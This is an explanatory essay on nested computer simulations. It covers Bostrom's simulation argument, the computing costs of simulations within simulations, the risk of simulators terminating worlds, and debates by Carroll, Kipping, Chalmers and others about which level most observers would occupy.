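# Nested simulations: what simulated worlds inside simulated worlds would cost, and whether the chain must end

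## How does the simulation argument lead to simulations within simulations?

A nested simulation is a computer simulation that runs inside another computer simulation. Today's simulations of weather, traffic and galaxies contain nobody who could build a computer. But suppose a civilization simulated people in enough detail to make them conscious. Those people could study their world, build computers in it and simulate people of their own, who could do the same. The result would be a stack of worlds, with each simulation running on computers in the world above it, and someone living in the stack might have no way to find out how many worlds are above or below their own.

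In *Reality+* (2022), a book on virtual worlds, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a 1960 short story by David Duncan in which the inventor of a computer simulation turns it off and then wonders whose computer he himself is part of. Daniel Galouye's 1964 novel *Simulacron-3* has simulated worlds inside simulated worlds, and Chalmers considers it the deepest early treatment of the simulation idea. The philosophical debate mostly goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* Its main argument needs only one layer of simulation, and Bostrom discusses many layers near the end.

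### Words for the levels

Base reality is the world that nobody simulates, and it counts as level 0. A simulation run in base reality is at level 1, a simulation inside that one is at level 2, and so on. Writers on this subject disagree about which direction is "up". In this report, "above" means closer to base reality and "below" means further from it, so simulators are always above the people they simulate.

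Writers disagree about whether base reality is the top or the bottom of the stack. Bostrom's 2003 paper puts it in the "basement", and Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, still calls it the bottom level. The physicist Sean Carroll calls it the top level, as does *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, counts from zero at base reality and uses "higher" for levels further away from it. "Ground" has been used for both ends. Thomas (2023) uses "ground-level" for the unsimulated world, while the blogger Scott Alexander uses it for the last level, where people lack the computing power to simulate anyone conscious.

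### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom first assumes substrate-independence, the view that consciousness does not require a biological brain and that a computer running the right program would have it too. His argument only needs this to be true of a program that reproduces the brain's computations in fine detail, for instance synapse by synapse.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), however, doubts that experience like ours could exist in many non-biological forms. He favours a view in which electrical oscillations in neurons play a central role, and a computer could represent these oscillations without having any. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that the parts of a computer really do interact, so a simulation can share the pattern of the oscillations. For him, the open question is how abstract the pattern that consciousness depends on is. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation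 Scenarios*, replies that his aim was to show that the usual reasons for believing in substrate-independence are poor. Each accepts that the other could be right. If Godfrey-Smith is right, there are no conscious people at level 1, so the stack of simulations never starts.

Bostrom next estimates how much computation an ancestor simulation would take, meaning a simulation of the whole mental history of humankind. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, multiplies by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and arrives at roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (The factors actually multiply to about ten times that, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) A computer with the mass of a planet, built with nanotechnology that engineers have already sketched, would perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Even at 10³⁶ operations each, it could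 run a million ancestor simulations every second. Simulating the surroundings would take more computation, but the simulators would need to fill them in only where someone is looking.

So a posthuman civilization, Bostrom's term for one that has most of the technology physical law allows, could run enormous numbers of these simulations. Let P be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that become posthuman, I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilization runs. For every unsimulated human history there are then P × I × N simulated ones, each with as many people in it. The simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

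S = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

If one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman (P), one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations (I), and each interested civilization runs a million (N), which would take the planet-sized computer a second, then P × I × N is 100 and S is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. With the same N, S would fall to a half if P × I fell to one in a million.

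The formula uses one average population for every civilization, though those that run simulations might have had far fewer people than those that never do. Thomas notes that Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a correction in 2011. Chalmers, in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, adds that the formula leaves out unsimulated beings who are not ordinary early humans but have experiences like theirs, such as robots, or posthumans who re-enact history with biological bodies on other planets. If there were enough of these beings, sims would be in the minority. Bostrom's figures leave a large margin for error, but they don't rule this out.

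Getting from "most people like you are sims" to "you are probably a sim" requires another premise, the indifference principle. Under this principle, if x per cent of the observers with experiences like yours are sims, and you have no other evidence about whether you are one, you should be x per cent confident that you are. Bostrom compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If you know that x per cent of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be x per cent confident that you carry it.

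Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, distinguishes four readings of the principle and argues that none supports the conclusion. One worry is that a person who sees a real table has evidence that a sim lacks, namely the table itself. Chalmers responds with an example in which you know that nine in ten zoo zebras are perfect holograms, and you happen to be looking at a real one. You should still be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram, because what you know about zoos outweighs any evidence the real animal gives you. That seems right, at least for someone who already accepts the nine-in-ten figure, and the simulation argument applies the principle only to people who already accept a similar figure for sims.

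Together, the premises imply that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they become posthuman; almost all posthuman civilizations lose interest in ancestor simulations; or almost all people with experiences like ours are sims, in which case we almost certainly are too. Bostrom does not say which of them is true. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2008) says that we are probably not simulated. In his 2025 FAQ, he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number. Harris attributes an estimate of about 20 per cent to an earlier paper by Bostrom and one of about 25 per cent to Chalmers.

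### From one level to many

The argument so far needs only one layer of simulation, but Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers a second. If simulated people became posthuman themselves, they could run ancestor simulations on computers in their simulated world. Such a computer would be a virtual machine, which is a program that behaves like a computer and runs other programs. Virtual machines are an everyday technology, and engineers can run one inside another for as many layers as they like.

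The philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected in 2008 that the idea of sims running simulations is confused. He argued that a sim only seems to build a computer, just as a brain in a vat cannot really build another brain in a vat. Bostrom replied that when a sim writes and runs a program, the computer in base reality goes through different steps than it would have otherwise, including the computation that the program specifies, whereas no program runs when you dream of writing one. Similarly, a Java applet, which is a small program that runs on a virtual machine, can implement a virtual machine of its own and run a second applet on it. The circuits of the one physical computer really carry out the second applet's computation. If that computation is a mind, Bostrom sees no reason why the number of layers beneath it should matter. It would be odd to hold that an emulation of a brain can be conscious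 but an emulation of an emulation cannot.

This answers Brueckner as long as substrate-independence holds. Anyone who rejects substrate-independence has no reason to accept conscious sims at either level 1 or level 2.

The 2003 paper argues that if humanity starts running ancestor simulations, that would be strong evidence that civilizations like ours neither die out too early nor lose interest in running them. That would leave the third possibility, so we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation. We would also have to suspect that our simulators are simulated, and perhaps their simulators as well. Bostrom notes, as a consideration against so many levels, that the people in base reality would have to supply the computing power for all of them. The IEET essay goes further and argues that if simulations are common, any given simulator is much more likely to be simulated than not.

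That last step does not follow from the formula, which counts people, not simulators. If people in base reality ran a million ancestor simulations and stopped each one before its inhabitants could run their own, sims would outnumber everyone else a million to one, but every simulator would live in base reality. In such a world, a civilization that managed to run a simulation would learn that it was not in one. Harris similarly argues that a successful simulation counts against the hypothesis that we live in a simulation whose limits prevent further simulations, but not against the hypothesis that we live in one without such limits. Without an independent reason to prefer either hypothesis, a successful simulation is ambiguous evidence about whether we are sims.

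Bostrom also suggests that nested simulations could give everyone a reason to behave morally. If no one can be sure of being in base reality, everyone has to consider that simulators might reward or punish them, possibly by moral standards. Even the people in base reality then have a selfish reason to behave well, since they can't tell that they are in it. That gives everyone in the simulations below them a little more reason to expect simulators who care about good behaviour. Bostrom presents the idea as speculative, and he gives no argument that the simulators' standards would be moral ones, which the idea requires.

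### Chalmers's version

In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers restates the core of the argument in a different form. He uses "humanlike" for beings with the same sorts of conscious experience as ours, and "sim blockers" for anything that would keep humanlike sims from greatly outnumbering humanlike nonsims. If there are no sim blockers, most humanlike beings are sims, and if most humanlike beings are sims, we are probably sims. Therefore either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims.

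Two of Chalmers's blockers, extinction and lack of interest, come from Bostrom. The others are that intelligent sims are impossible, that conscious sims are impossible, that sims take too much computing power, and that simulators will avoid making conscious sims. Bostrom assumes that conscious sims are possible and that there will be enough computing power, and he includes only extinction and lack of interest in his conclusion. Chalmers calls this division fairly arbitrary. He also argues that the premises show we should be confident that either there are blockers or we are sims, not that either there are blockers or we should be confident that we are sims. Someone who gives even odds to there being a blocker can accept every premise and still put the chance of being a sim at only about a half.

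### Could we be the sims we create?

Chalmers disagrees with Bostrom about what our own simulations would tell us about ourselves. If you have just created a trillion sims, you know you are not one of them, because you did not create yourself. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to "exogenous" humanlike beings, which excludes the sims we create, the sims they create, and so on.

In a stack of simulations, the sims below us don't count toward the chance that we are simulated, because we know we are not among them. A civilization could run a million simulations with a million more inside each, and the number of sims alone would give it no reason to think that anyone was simulating it. Lower levels can raise the chance of higher ones only indirectly, as evidence that humanlike beings can make sims and choose to. In Chalmers's example, if you press a red button and create a trillion sims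 who each experience pressing a green one, you know you are none of those. But for all you know, someone pressed a green button and created a trillion sims who each experience pressing a red one, and you might well be one of them.

Bostrom disagrees about the starting point. He holds that if you create a trillion sims who are exact copies of you, each of whom also has the experience of creating a trillion sims, you should be far more confident that you are one of the copies than that you are their creator. The idea goes back to a case by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr. Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. In Chalmers's retelling, Earth's defenders make ten exact duplicates of him, all having the same experiences, and announce that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. By the indifference principle, Dr. Evil should think it ten times likelier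 that he is a duplicate than that he is the original, and so should not press it. Many philosophers reject this and hold that the original has reason to believe he is the original. An argument that Bostrom uses against a related objection also counts against their view. If everyone in such a position guesses that they are among the few originals, almost everyone guesses wrong.

The dispute concerns our own situation as well as that of exotic duplicates. Future people who run a simulation of the twenty-first century can tell that they are not in it, because the people in it run no such simulation. People in the actual twenty-first century cannot tell, because their experiences match those of their simulated copies. On Bostrom's principle, then, simulations run by our descendants would bear directly on whether we are in a simulation now. Chalmers's count leaves those simulations out if "we"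 includes our descendants.

The two views disagree most about a sim blocker that Chalmers mentions briefly, "We are alone". Suppose we knew that the only humanlike beings anywhere were one unsimulated population and the sims descended from it, and that the population's descendants simulated its past a trillion times. Bostrom's reasoning would make it nearly certain that we are sims. If we may instead assume that we are the unsimulated population, there could be a trillion simulated worlds below ours and none above it.

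## Who pays for the inner levels, and would simulators let them run?

Hardware in base reality has to carry out every computation in the stack, including a sum that someone at level 2 does on a computer. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), the philosopher Preston Greene concludes that the computing power and aims of the simulators in base reality limit the number of levels.

Each layer also adds overhead, so simulation efficiency, the number of operations obtained inside a simulation for each operation used on the level above, is below 1. If it is a tenth at every level, an operation at level 1 takes ten operations in base reality, one at level 2 takes a hundred, and one at level 8 takes a hundred million.

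### What simulators can fake

Simulators can avoid most of the computation a world would need by filling it in only where someone is looking. Bostrom suggests that they could skip the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in compressed form. If anyone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

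Bostrom makes an exception for systems that people build to use microscopic processes they don't observe, and whose results they can check independently. The main example is a computer, which a simulation may have to represent continuously, down to single logic elements. Bostrom doesn't think this matters yet, because the combined power of all our computers is negligible by posthuman standards, but he concedes in a footnote that simulating our computers might eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains.

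The Bitcoin network shows why checkable results are hard to fake. Its computers search for numbers that pass a test. Finding one takes an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can check it in an instant, so a simulator can't make one up. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, put the network's computing at around 10²³ operations per second. If a brain takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, that equals the computing of ten million brains.

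Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, think that Bostrom also underestimates the computation needed to simulate the rest of the world. Bostrom notes that the human senses take in only about 10⁸ bits per second. They reply that this measures the size of the answer, not the work of computing it. Chess is hard to solve even though a game has only three possible results.

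Simulators could also fake an inner simulation by showing its owners convincing summaries and editing their minds whenever they noticed a fault. This would take little computation, but the people at level 1 would only believe that level 2 existed, and nobody would live there.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that base reality (level 0) has one of Bostrom's planet-sized computers, which performs 10⁴² operations per second. Suppose also that a tenth of each level's computing goes to simulations, and that simulation efficiency is a tenth. Each level then has a hundredth of the computing of the level above, so level k has 10^(42−2k) operations per second. Simulating a world of ten billion people takes 10²⁶ operations per second for their brains alone. Level 8 has exactly that much, so it is the last level.

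This assumes one simulation per level. Suppose each world instead divides its simulation budget equally among 1,000 worlds. Each simulated world then gets a hundred-thousandth of the computing of the world above it, and the stack ends at level 3. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (Kipping, 2020) also divides computing this way, so more simulations mean less for each.

| Level | Operations per second, one world per level | Operations per second for each world, 1,000 simulations per world |
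|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁴² | 10⁴² |
| 1 | 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁷ |
| 2 | 10³⁸ | 10³² |
| 3 | 10³⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 10³⁴ | 10²² (too little) |
| 8 | 10²⁶ | none |

Even a million planet-sized computers in base reality would add only three levels to the first stack and one to the second.

Running the simulations slowly helps more. The example has every level running at normal speed, but a slow simulation needs much less computing per second. Level 12 of the first stack would have 10¹⁸ operations per second, a hundred-millionth of what its people need to run at normal speed, so a seventy-year life there would take seven billion years in base reality. The limit is then the total number of operations that base reality can perform before its civilization ends. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard expect most simulators to prefer fewer people at a higher speed, because a very slow simulation is of little use to them. Turchin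 and colleagues think that inner worlds typically run faster than outer ones, as when someone reads a novel covering many years in one night. Simulating conscious people at such speeds would take more computing per second, which would make the stack shallower.

### Why nesting could leave sims in the minority

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that simulations within simulations may keep the number of sims below the number of unsimulated people, although one would expect nesting to increase the number of sims.

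Let c be the fraction of people in a civilization's whole history who have advanced computers, R the number of brains that each of them could simulate at normal speed, d the share of this power that they devote to simulating conscious people, and e the simulation efficiency. Let E be the cost of simulating one person's surroundings, as a multiple of the cost of simulating that person's brain. A simulated person then costs as much as 1 + E brains, and the ratio of the population at one level to the population at the level above is

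r = (c × d × R × e) / (1 + E)

R could be huge. By their estimate, a computer with the mass of a human brain could simulate 1.4 × 10²⁵ brains using a billionth of the computing power that physics allows. Unless c × d is almost zero, r looks certain to be enormous, which is Bostrom's argument in other symbols.

But the simulated people will have computers too. If a fraction c of them have machines worth R brains each, and use a share d of that power for simulations of their own, their simulators have to carry out all of those operations. Averaged over everyone in the simulation, this adds at least c × d × R to the cost of a person's surroundings, so E is at least c × d × R. Put this into the formula, and c × d × R cancels out:

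r < e

Suppose c × d × R is a million and efficiency is a tenth. If sims never build advanced computers and simulating their surroundings takes no computing, base reality can run 100,000 sims for each person in it. If the sims do build advanced computers, base reality can run only about one sim for every ten people, because almost all the computing goes into the sims' machines.

If r is the same at every level, level i has rⁱ times the population of base reality. The total across all levels is less than 1/(1 − r) times the base population, so the simulated share of all people is less than r, and therefore less than e. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think e is probably under 50 per cent, because even an advanced civilization would be likely to need at least two physical operations for each logical operation in a quantum computation. They also reach a limit of 50 per cent without estimating e,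 by assuming that simulated civilizations use no more computing power for simulations than for everything else.

Simulators in base reality have access to every level below them, so they could avoid some of the overhead by running an inner simulation's computations directly, instead of simulating a computer that simulates a computer. In the worked example, the tenfold overhead would then apply only once, and the first stack would reach level 15 if the simulators gave the computing power they saved to the inner worlds. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard mention this possibility in a footnote and answer that efficiency would still be below 1. That is enough to preserve r < e, but with a higher e the 50 per cent limit might have to depend on their assumption about how much computing power simulators devote to simulations.

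A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats all levels as alike. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard accept that the values could vary and work with averages. Total computing has to shrink on the way down, however, and there are two ways for it to do so: each level can have fewer people, or its people can have worse computers. If computers are equally good at every level, the population has to fall. If the computers at the lower level are worth only R′ brains each, the same steps give

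r < e × R / R′

In the worked example with 1,000 simulations per world, computing per person falls by a factor of 100,000 at each level. The limit on r is then 10,000, and its actual value is 1,000. Level 3 would contain a billion worlds with 10¹⁹ people, compared with ten billion people in base reality. Simulators can have a full-sized humankind at every level if they accept that its computers get worse at each deeper level, and almost everyone is then a sim.

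### Stopping early

Simulators who don't want to run inner levels can end a simulation before its people build any. Simulating one planet-sized computer would take 10¹⁶ times as much computing power as simulating the brains of ten billion people. Bostrom says that even a single posthuman civilization might take too much computing power to simulate. If so, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. Being sims would make it less likely that almost all civilizations die out before becoming posthuman, but that is little comfort if our simulators will stop us at the same point. Bostrom concludes that our best hope would then be that posthumans lose interest in ancestor simulations.

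In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson expects many simulations to be small from the start, because detail takes a lot of computing. Engineers already limit detail to where it is most needed, for instance by simulating a vibrating aeroplane wing more finely where it bends more. Hanson imagines a simulation built so that a visitor from the future can attend a party at the turn of the millennium. It lasts one night and contains only the people in the building and perhaps a few others visible from it. If the visitor goes out for a walk, the simulators might erase the other guests and use the computing for people in the street. A simulated guest has no reason to save for retirement, and one who wants to live as long as possible should keep the party entertaining and discourage anyone from leaving.

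We wouldn't know which kind of simulation we were in, but Hanson thinks the various possibilities push our decisions in similar directions. If few simulations last through all of human history, our world is more likely to end soon, so we should live more for today. Distant people may be crude fakes, so we should care less about them. We should be entertaining, take part in important events and keep famous people interested in us, because a famous person might be a visitor who will end the simulation when they get bored. We should also want our world to look as if it will become rich, since the simulators' own past led to a rich society.

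The paper does not discuss simulations within simulations. Its last piece of advice becomes awkward once they are possible, because simulators may no longer want to supply the computing power for a world that actually gets rich enough to run its own simulations.

Hanson did discuss the subject on a mailing list, the day after the date on the paper's first version. He had written there that any one simulation was very unlikely to continue until its people began large simulations of their own. Robert Bradbury (2001), the source of Bostrom's figure for a planet-sized computer, objected that simulators might want to see whether civilizations survive that stage. Hanson replied on 15 March 2001 that the relative cost matters. He argued that many simulations may run to the end, but the later part of each costs vastly more than the earlier part, so there should be many more simulations of people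 like us than of civilizations that simulate others.

Hanson gives no figures, but Bostrom's way of estimating the computation required supports the point. Suppose every ancestor simulation takes the same number of operations on the machine that runs it, and efficiency is a tenth. The first complete ancestor simulation that sims run then takes their own simulators ten times as many operations as the sims' whole mental history up to that point. A million of them would take ten million times as many. Simulators might find the later period more interesting, as Bradbury suggested, but they would need that much more computation to simulate it as many times as the earlier one.

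Even simulations that need few resources won't be run if nobody wants them, and Hanson later came to doubt that anyone would. *Sim Argument Confidence*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, argues that our interest in past eras fades quickly with cultural distance, so our descendants will probably make few simulations of people like us.

People at a deep level also depend on every level above them. The IEET essay points out that if any simulation above ours ends, ours ends with it, whether someone switches it off or a war destroys the computer running it. If each level above had a 1 per cent chance per century of ending everything below it, a world at level 8 would face a risk of nearly 8 per cent per century. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard take the fact that our world has lasted so long as evidence that we are not very deep in a stack, assuming that its past is real. The risk would be greater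 if simulations ran slowly, since whole civilizations above could rise and fall within a single simulated lifetime.

### Should fear of termination stop us from simulating anyone?

Greene argues that the risk of termination is a reason not to create ancestor simulations. If simulated people ran ancestor simulations, and the people in those ran more, the original program might never finish, and programmers usually terminate such programs. Simulators could instead change the simulated laws of physics so that computers able to run ancestor simulations don't work, or change the simulated people so that they don't want to build them. But Greene thinks that many simulators would be rerunning history with small variations, for instance to find out what caused the First World War, and changing the physics or the people in these ways would make the results useless.

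Any limit we set on our own simulations would be evidence about the limit we live under. Greene illustrates this with Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent nesting, it terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. Margaret then has to consider that she may be simulated herself, since the simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original for running the program or leaving it alone. Greene gives running it a value of 1 in base reality and −1 in a simulation, and not running it a value of 0. If all the Margarets decide alike and a million of them are simulated, then a Margaret who decides to run the program is almost certainly simulated, and the expected value of running it is very close to −1.

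That conclusion follows from evidential decision theory, in which you evaluate an act by what is likely to be true given that you perform it. Causal decision theory, in which you evaluate an act by what it would bring about, may give no stable answer. The surer Margaret is that she will run the program, the surer she should be that running it would end her world, but the surer she is that she won't, the safer it looks. Greene thinks running it is irrational either way. If civilizations generally see this, they will not run ancestor simulations, and we have reason to believe we are not in one.

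One objection is that Margaret, unlike us, knows that nesting brings termination. Greene answers that scientists don't accept even a small risk of destroying the world, and that if the Large Hadron Collider had carried a 1 per cent risk, or perhaps even a 0.001 per cent risk, its expected rewards would have had to be extreme for the research to continue.

One objection is that this would count against all advanced technology, since everything we build adds to the computing needed to simulate us. Greene replies that other programs need a limited amount of computing, while simulations within simulations need an unlimited amount if nothing stops them. This is doubtful, because a simulated computer that can perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second has the same limit whether it is proving theorems or simulating people. In the worked example, the levels run out by themselves. Simulators could also slow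 the whole simulation down, and Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard note that its inhabitants couldn't detect this. If simulators do terminate worlds to save computing, we should worry about any very large computer, whether or not it runs simulations.

Turchin and colleagues have a better reply to the claim that we are probably not simulated. They point out that nearly every civilization would have to accept Greene's reasoning, and some may take the risk anyway. Our simulators might also be aliens, whose decisions need not resemble ours. On recklessness, Greene argues that any civilization that survives long enough to run ancestor simulations must already have learned to control dangerous technologies such as nanobots. But nanobots could destroy a reckless civilization in base reality, whereas running ancestor simulations there carries no risk of termination, because nobody above could switch it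 off. A civilization there could safely ignore Greene's argument, and if it ran a million simulations, it could make up for many cautious civilizations.

This reply doesn't make termination less likely for those who are simulated. Turchin and colleagues rank an overload of base reality's computers as the most probable cause of termination. In *Don't Fear The Simulators* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander dismisses the fear that simulators would destroy us for discovering them, but takes overload more seriously. He would leave the problem until we have superintelligent advisers.

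### Many shallow simulations

Early stopping also removes the basis for Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's limit. Their limit depends on how much computation it takes to simulate the computers that sims build, and they say they could not derive it without assuming that simulated civilizations run simulations of their own. If simulators end every simulation before that point, they never have to simulate those computers, and E falls to the computation needed for more ordinary surroundings.

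In the worked example, base reality has 10⁴⁰ operations per second for its simulations. This could run 10¹⁴ worlds of ten billion people side by side instead of a single stack eight levels deep, counting only the computation for their brains. Even if simulating each person's surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as the brain, there would be room for about 10¹¹ worlds. If base reality also had ten billion people, sims would outnumber unsimulated people by about a hundred billion to one, even though all the sims would live at level 1 and none would ever simulate anyone.

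## At which level would most observers live, and does that refute the simulation argument?

If simulators let their sims run simulations, most worlds may be at the lowest level. In *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), Carroll uses this as an objection to the simulation argument. He credits the starting point to an audience member at a conference in Banff, who remarked during a discussion with Chalmers that simulated civilizations could run simulations too, but would have less computing power than their simulators.

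### Carroll's conundrum

Carroll sets out the simulation argument like this:

1. It is easy to imagine that we will create many simulated civilizations.
2. Anything that easy to imagine probably happens somewhere in the universe.
3. So there are probably many simulated civilizations, and sims far outnumber people like us.
4. It is just as easy to imagine that our universe is one of many that a civilization above us is simulating.
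5. We should assume that we are typical of all the observers in this whole collection of worlds.
6. A typical observer is a sim.
7. So we are probably sims.

Carroll adds that computing power shrinks with depth, so there is a last level, where nobody can simulate a realistic civilization. Civilizations that can run simulations usually run many, so the last level holds most of the observers. If we are typical, we should expect to live there and to be unable to simulate anyone. But the argument started from the premise that we could easily do so. Carroll concludes that at least one premise is false. He questions whether simulation is that easy, and he thinks the assumption that we are typical has almost no justification.

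This isn't quite a contradiction, because simulating people could be impossible here, on the last level, and still be easy on the levels above. But our evidence that civilizations can run simulations comes from what we know about computers in our own world, and the argument's conclusion is that our world probably can't run them.

Bostrom answers a similar worry, that simulated people can't trust their evidence about what computers can do. If we are in a simulation, the world above ours permits simulations. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument goes through. Either way, at least one of Bostrom's three possibilities holds. This also answers Carroll, unless our apparent ability to run simulations counts as evidence that we are not on the last level.

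### Kipping's count of worlds

Kipping gives the stack a formula. Every world that runs simulations runs λ of them. Base reality always does so, and each simulated world does so with probability p. For every level k from 1 to the last, the number of worlds is then

n = p^(k−1) × λ^k

Suppose each simulating world runs 1,000 simulations (λ = 1,000), half of the simulated worlds run simulations in turn (p = 0.5), and there are four generations. Kipping counts generations from 1, so level k is generation k + 1. Base reality is one world, level 1 has 1,000, level 2 has 500,000 and level 3 has 250 million. Level 3 therefore holds 99.8 per cent of all worlds. Adding more generations would barely change the last level's share, which is close to 1 − 1/(pλ) whenever pλ is large.

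Kipping thinks Carroll's conundrum "somewhat" dissolves because people on the last level could still make very detailed simulations that fell just short of consciousness. They would reasonably think that conscious simulations were possible, so they could accept the argument's premises and would arrive at Bostrom's three possibilities like everyone else. Our own optimism about simulating people is therefore poor evidence that we could do it.

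Despite these numbers, Kipping puts the chance that we are sims below 50 per cent. The count only applies if somebody runs simulations with conscious inhabitants, and perhaps nobody ever does. Kipping gives each of these two hypotheses a probability of one half. If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly in base reality. If somebody does, and there are N simulated worlds, our chance of being in base reality is 1/(N + 1). Averaging the two gives

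probability of base reality = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

which is always more than a half, however large N is.

The half comes from the starting odds, not from the stack of simulations. Someone who began with an 80 per cent chance that civilizations run simulations would end up with nearly an 80 per cent chance of being a sim. Kipping acknowledges that the even split can be challenged, and suggests that it may give the simulation hypothesis too much weight because that hypothesis is the more complicated of the two. The calculation does show that a huge number of sims in one scenario can't by itself make that scenario likely.

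Kipping repeats the calculation using the fact that our world has run no such simulations, and again gets a probability of slightly more than a half that we live in base reality. This version treats a world that hasn't run simulations yet as one that never will. If the simulation hypothesis is true, base reality in the model always runs simulations at some point, so a world without any must be simulated. But people living in base reality before its first simulation would have the same evidence as we do.

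If we did start simulating people, the odds would change sharply. In the example, 250,501 worlds run simulations and only one of them is base reality. We would also know we were not on the last level.

### Worlds or people?

In Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's model, by contrast, population shrinks with depth. If each level has a tenth of the population of the level above, more than 90 per cent of all beings live in base reality, however many levels there are, and a being is least likely to live in the last level.

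Part of the disagreement is about whether to count worlds or sims. Kipping counts worlds, and says that counting sims would make no noticeable difference if every world has about the same number of them. That assumption needs defending, because total computing falls with depth. The table uses Kipping's example, with ten billion people in base reality. In one column every world has the same population, and in the other each simulated world has a ten-thousandth of the population of the world above it.

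| Level | Worlds | Total people, equal populations | Total people, shrinking populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 trillion | 1 billion |
| 2 | 500,000 | 5,000 trillion | 50 million |
| 3 | 250 million | 2.5 million trillion | none (less than one person per world) |

If every world has the same population, 99.8 per cent of people live on level 3. If populations shrink with each level, the stack ends at level 2, in worlds of a hundred people each. That level still has 99.8 per cent of the worlds, but 90 per cent of all people live in base reality. Someone who asks which world they are in should count people rather than worlds, since nobody could find themselves in an empty world.

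The other part of the disagreement is whether worlds can take less computation to run and still have conscious inhabitants. Kipping thinks they can become coarser, smaller and cruder at deeper levels while still giving their inhabitants what we would recognize as reality. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard reply, in effect, that the complexity of sims and of their physics cannot keep falling.

Both seem right, but at different levels. Each level can have more people than the one above as long as simulators can still reduce the computation used for scenery and for their sims' computers. But a conscious brain requires some minimum amount of computation, so once simulators have cut everything else, worlds that use less computation must have fewer people. Most observers could well live several levels down, then, but only if the worlds there are more limited in some respect. Chalmers's reply to Carroll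 depends on whether their inhabitants would notice.

### Chalmers and the ants

Carroll argues that most conscious beings live in impoverished worlds. In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers replies that the simulation argument is only about beings with experiences like ours. Our experiences indicate a rich world, one where people could build many simulations, so we already know that we don't live in an impoverished world, however many other beings do.

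Chalmers compares Carroll's reasoning to an argument that ants can't be conscious. If ants were conscious, the great majority of conscious beings would be ants or something simpler, so we should expect to be ants. We are not ants, so ants are not conscious. This argument works only if we should expect to be typical conscious beings and reject any hypothesis that makes us untypical. Chalmers finds that assumption far from obvious, since we are already untypical in many ways.

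Kipping's example shows how much depends on whether we should expect to be typical. Suppose that people on the last level can see that their world is impoverished, and that everyone else can see that theirs is rich. Only 0.2 per cent of the worlds in the stack are then rich. If we should expect to be typical, finding ourselves in a rich world is strong evidence that the stack doesn't exist. Someone who began with even odds between this stack and a universe where nobody runs simulations would be left with a 0.2 per cent chance that the stack exists. If we shouldn't, finding ourselves in a rich world only narrows our possible place in the stack to its 501,001 rich worlds, all but one of which are simulated.

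Carroll's own reason for rejecting typicality comes from *Are We Typical?* by the physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007). They imagine a theory which predicts that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere. Because Jupiter is so much larger than the Earth, these Jovians would greatly outnumber us. It would be absurd to reject the theory only because it makes humans untypical of the solar system's intelligent beings. Doing so would mean multiplying the theory's probability by H/(H + J), the chance that a random draw from H humans and J Jovians picks a human, but nobody made such a draw. Hartle and Srednicki point out that their paper has two human authors, and that treating each as a separate draw would mean squaring the factor, which is clearly wrong.

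Other physicists replied that science can't do without typicality. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, a 2007 paper on cosmology, argues that we assume it every time we interpret an experiment. Bostrom gives an example in an episode of Carroll's podcast, *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Suppose that, on a rival theory, the average is 3.1 degrees, and the universe is so large that chance fluctuations produce every possible reading somewhere. Both theories then predict that somebody will measure 2.7. To count our measurement as evidence that the average is 2.7, we have to assume that we probably see what most observers see.

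Carroll accepts the consequence and says that he couldn't choose between the theories in that case. This is hard to accept because, as Bostrom says, the universe may well be that large, and we still seem to learn something about it from astronomy. Don Page's *Typicality Defended* (2007) takes a middle position. Page agrees that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us atypical, but he holds that the probabilities a theory assigns to all possible observations must add up to one, so a theory on which observations like ours are rare gives them a low probability.

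So some form of typicality is hard to avoid. But the temperature example only compares astronomers who get different readings, so it doesn't show that we should regard ourselves as random draws from a class that includes ants, or people whose worlds are visibly unlike ours. Bostrom suggests in the podcast that the right class may be narrower than all observers, but admits that there is no settled way to choose it. The simulation argument needs only the indifference principle, which applies to observers with experiences like ours. Someone can therefore consistently accept the simulation argument and reject Carroll's objection.

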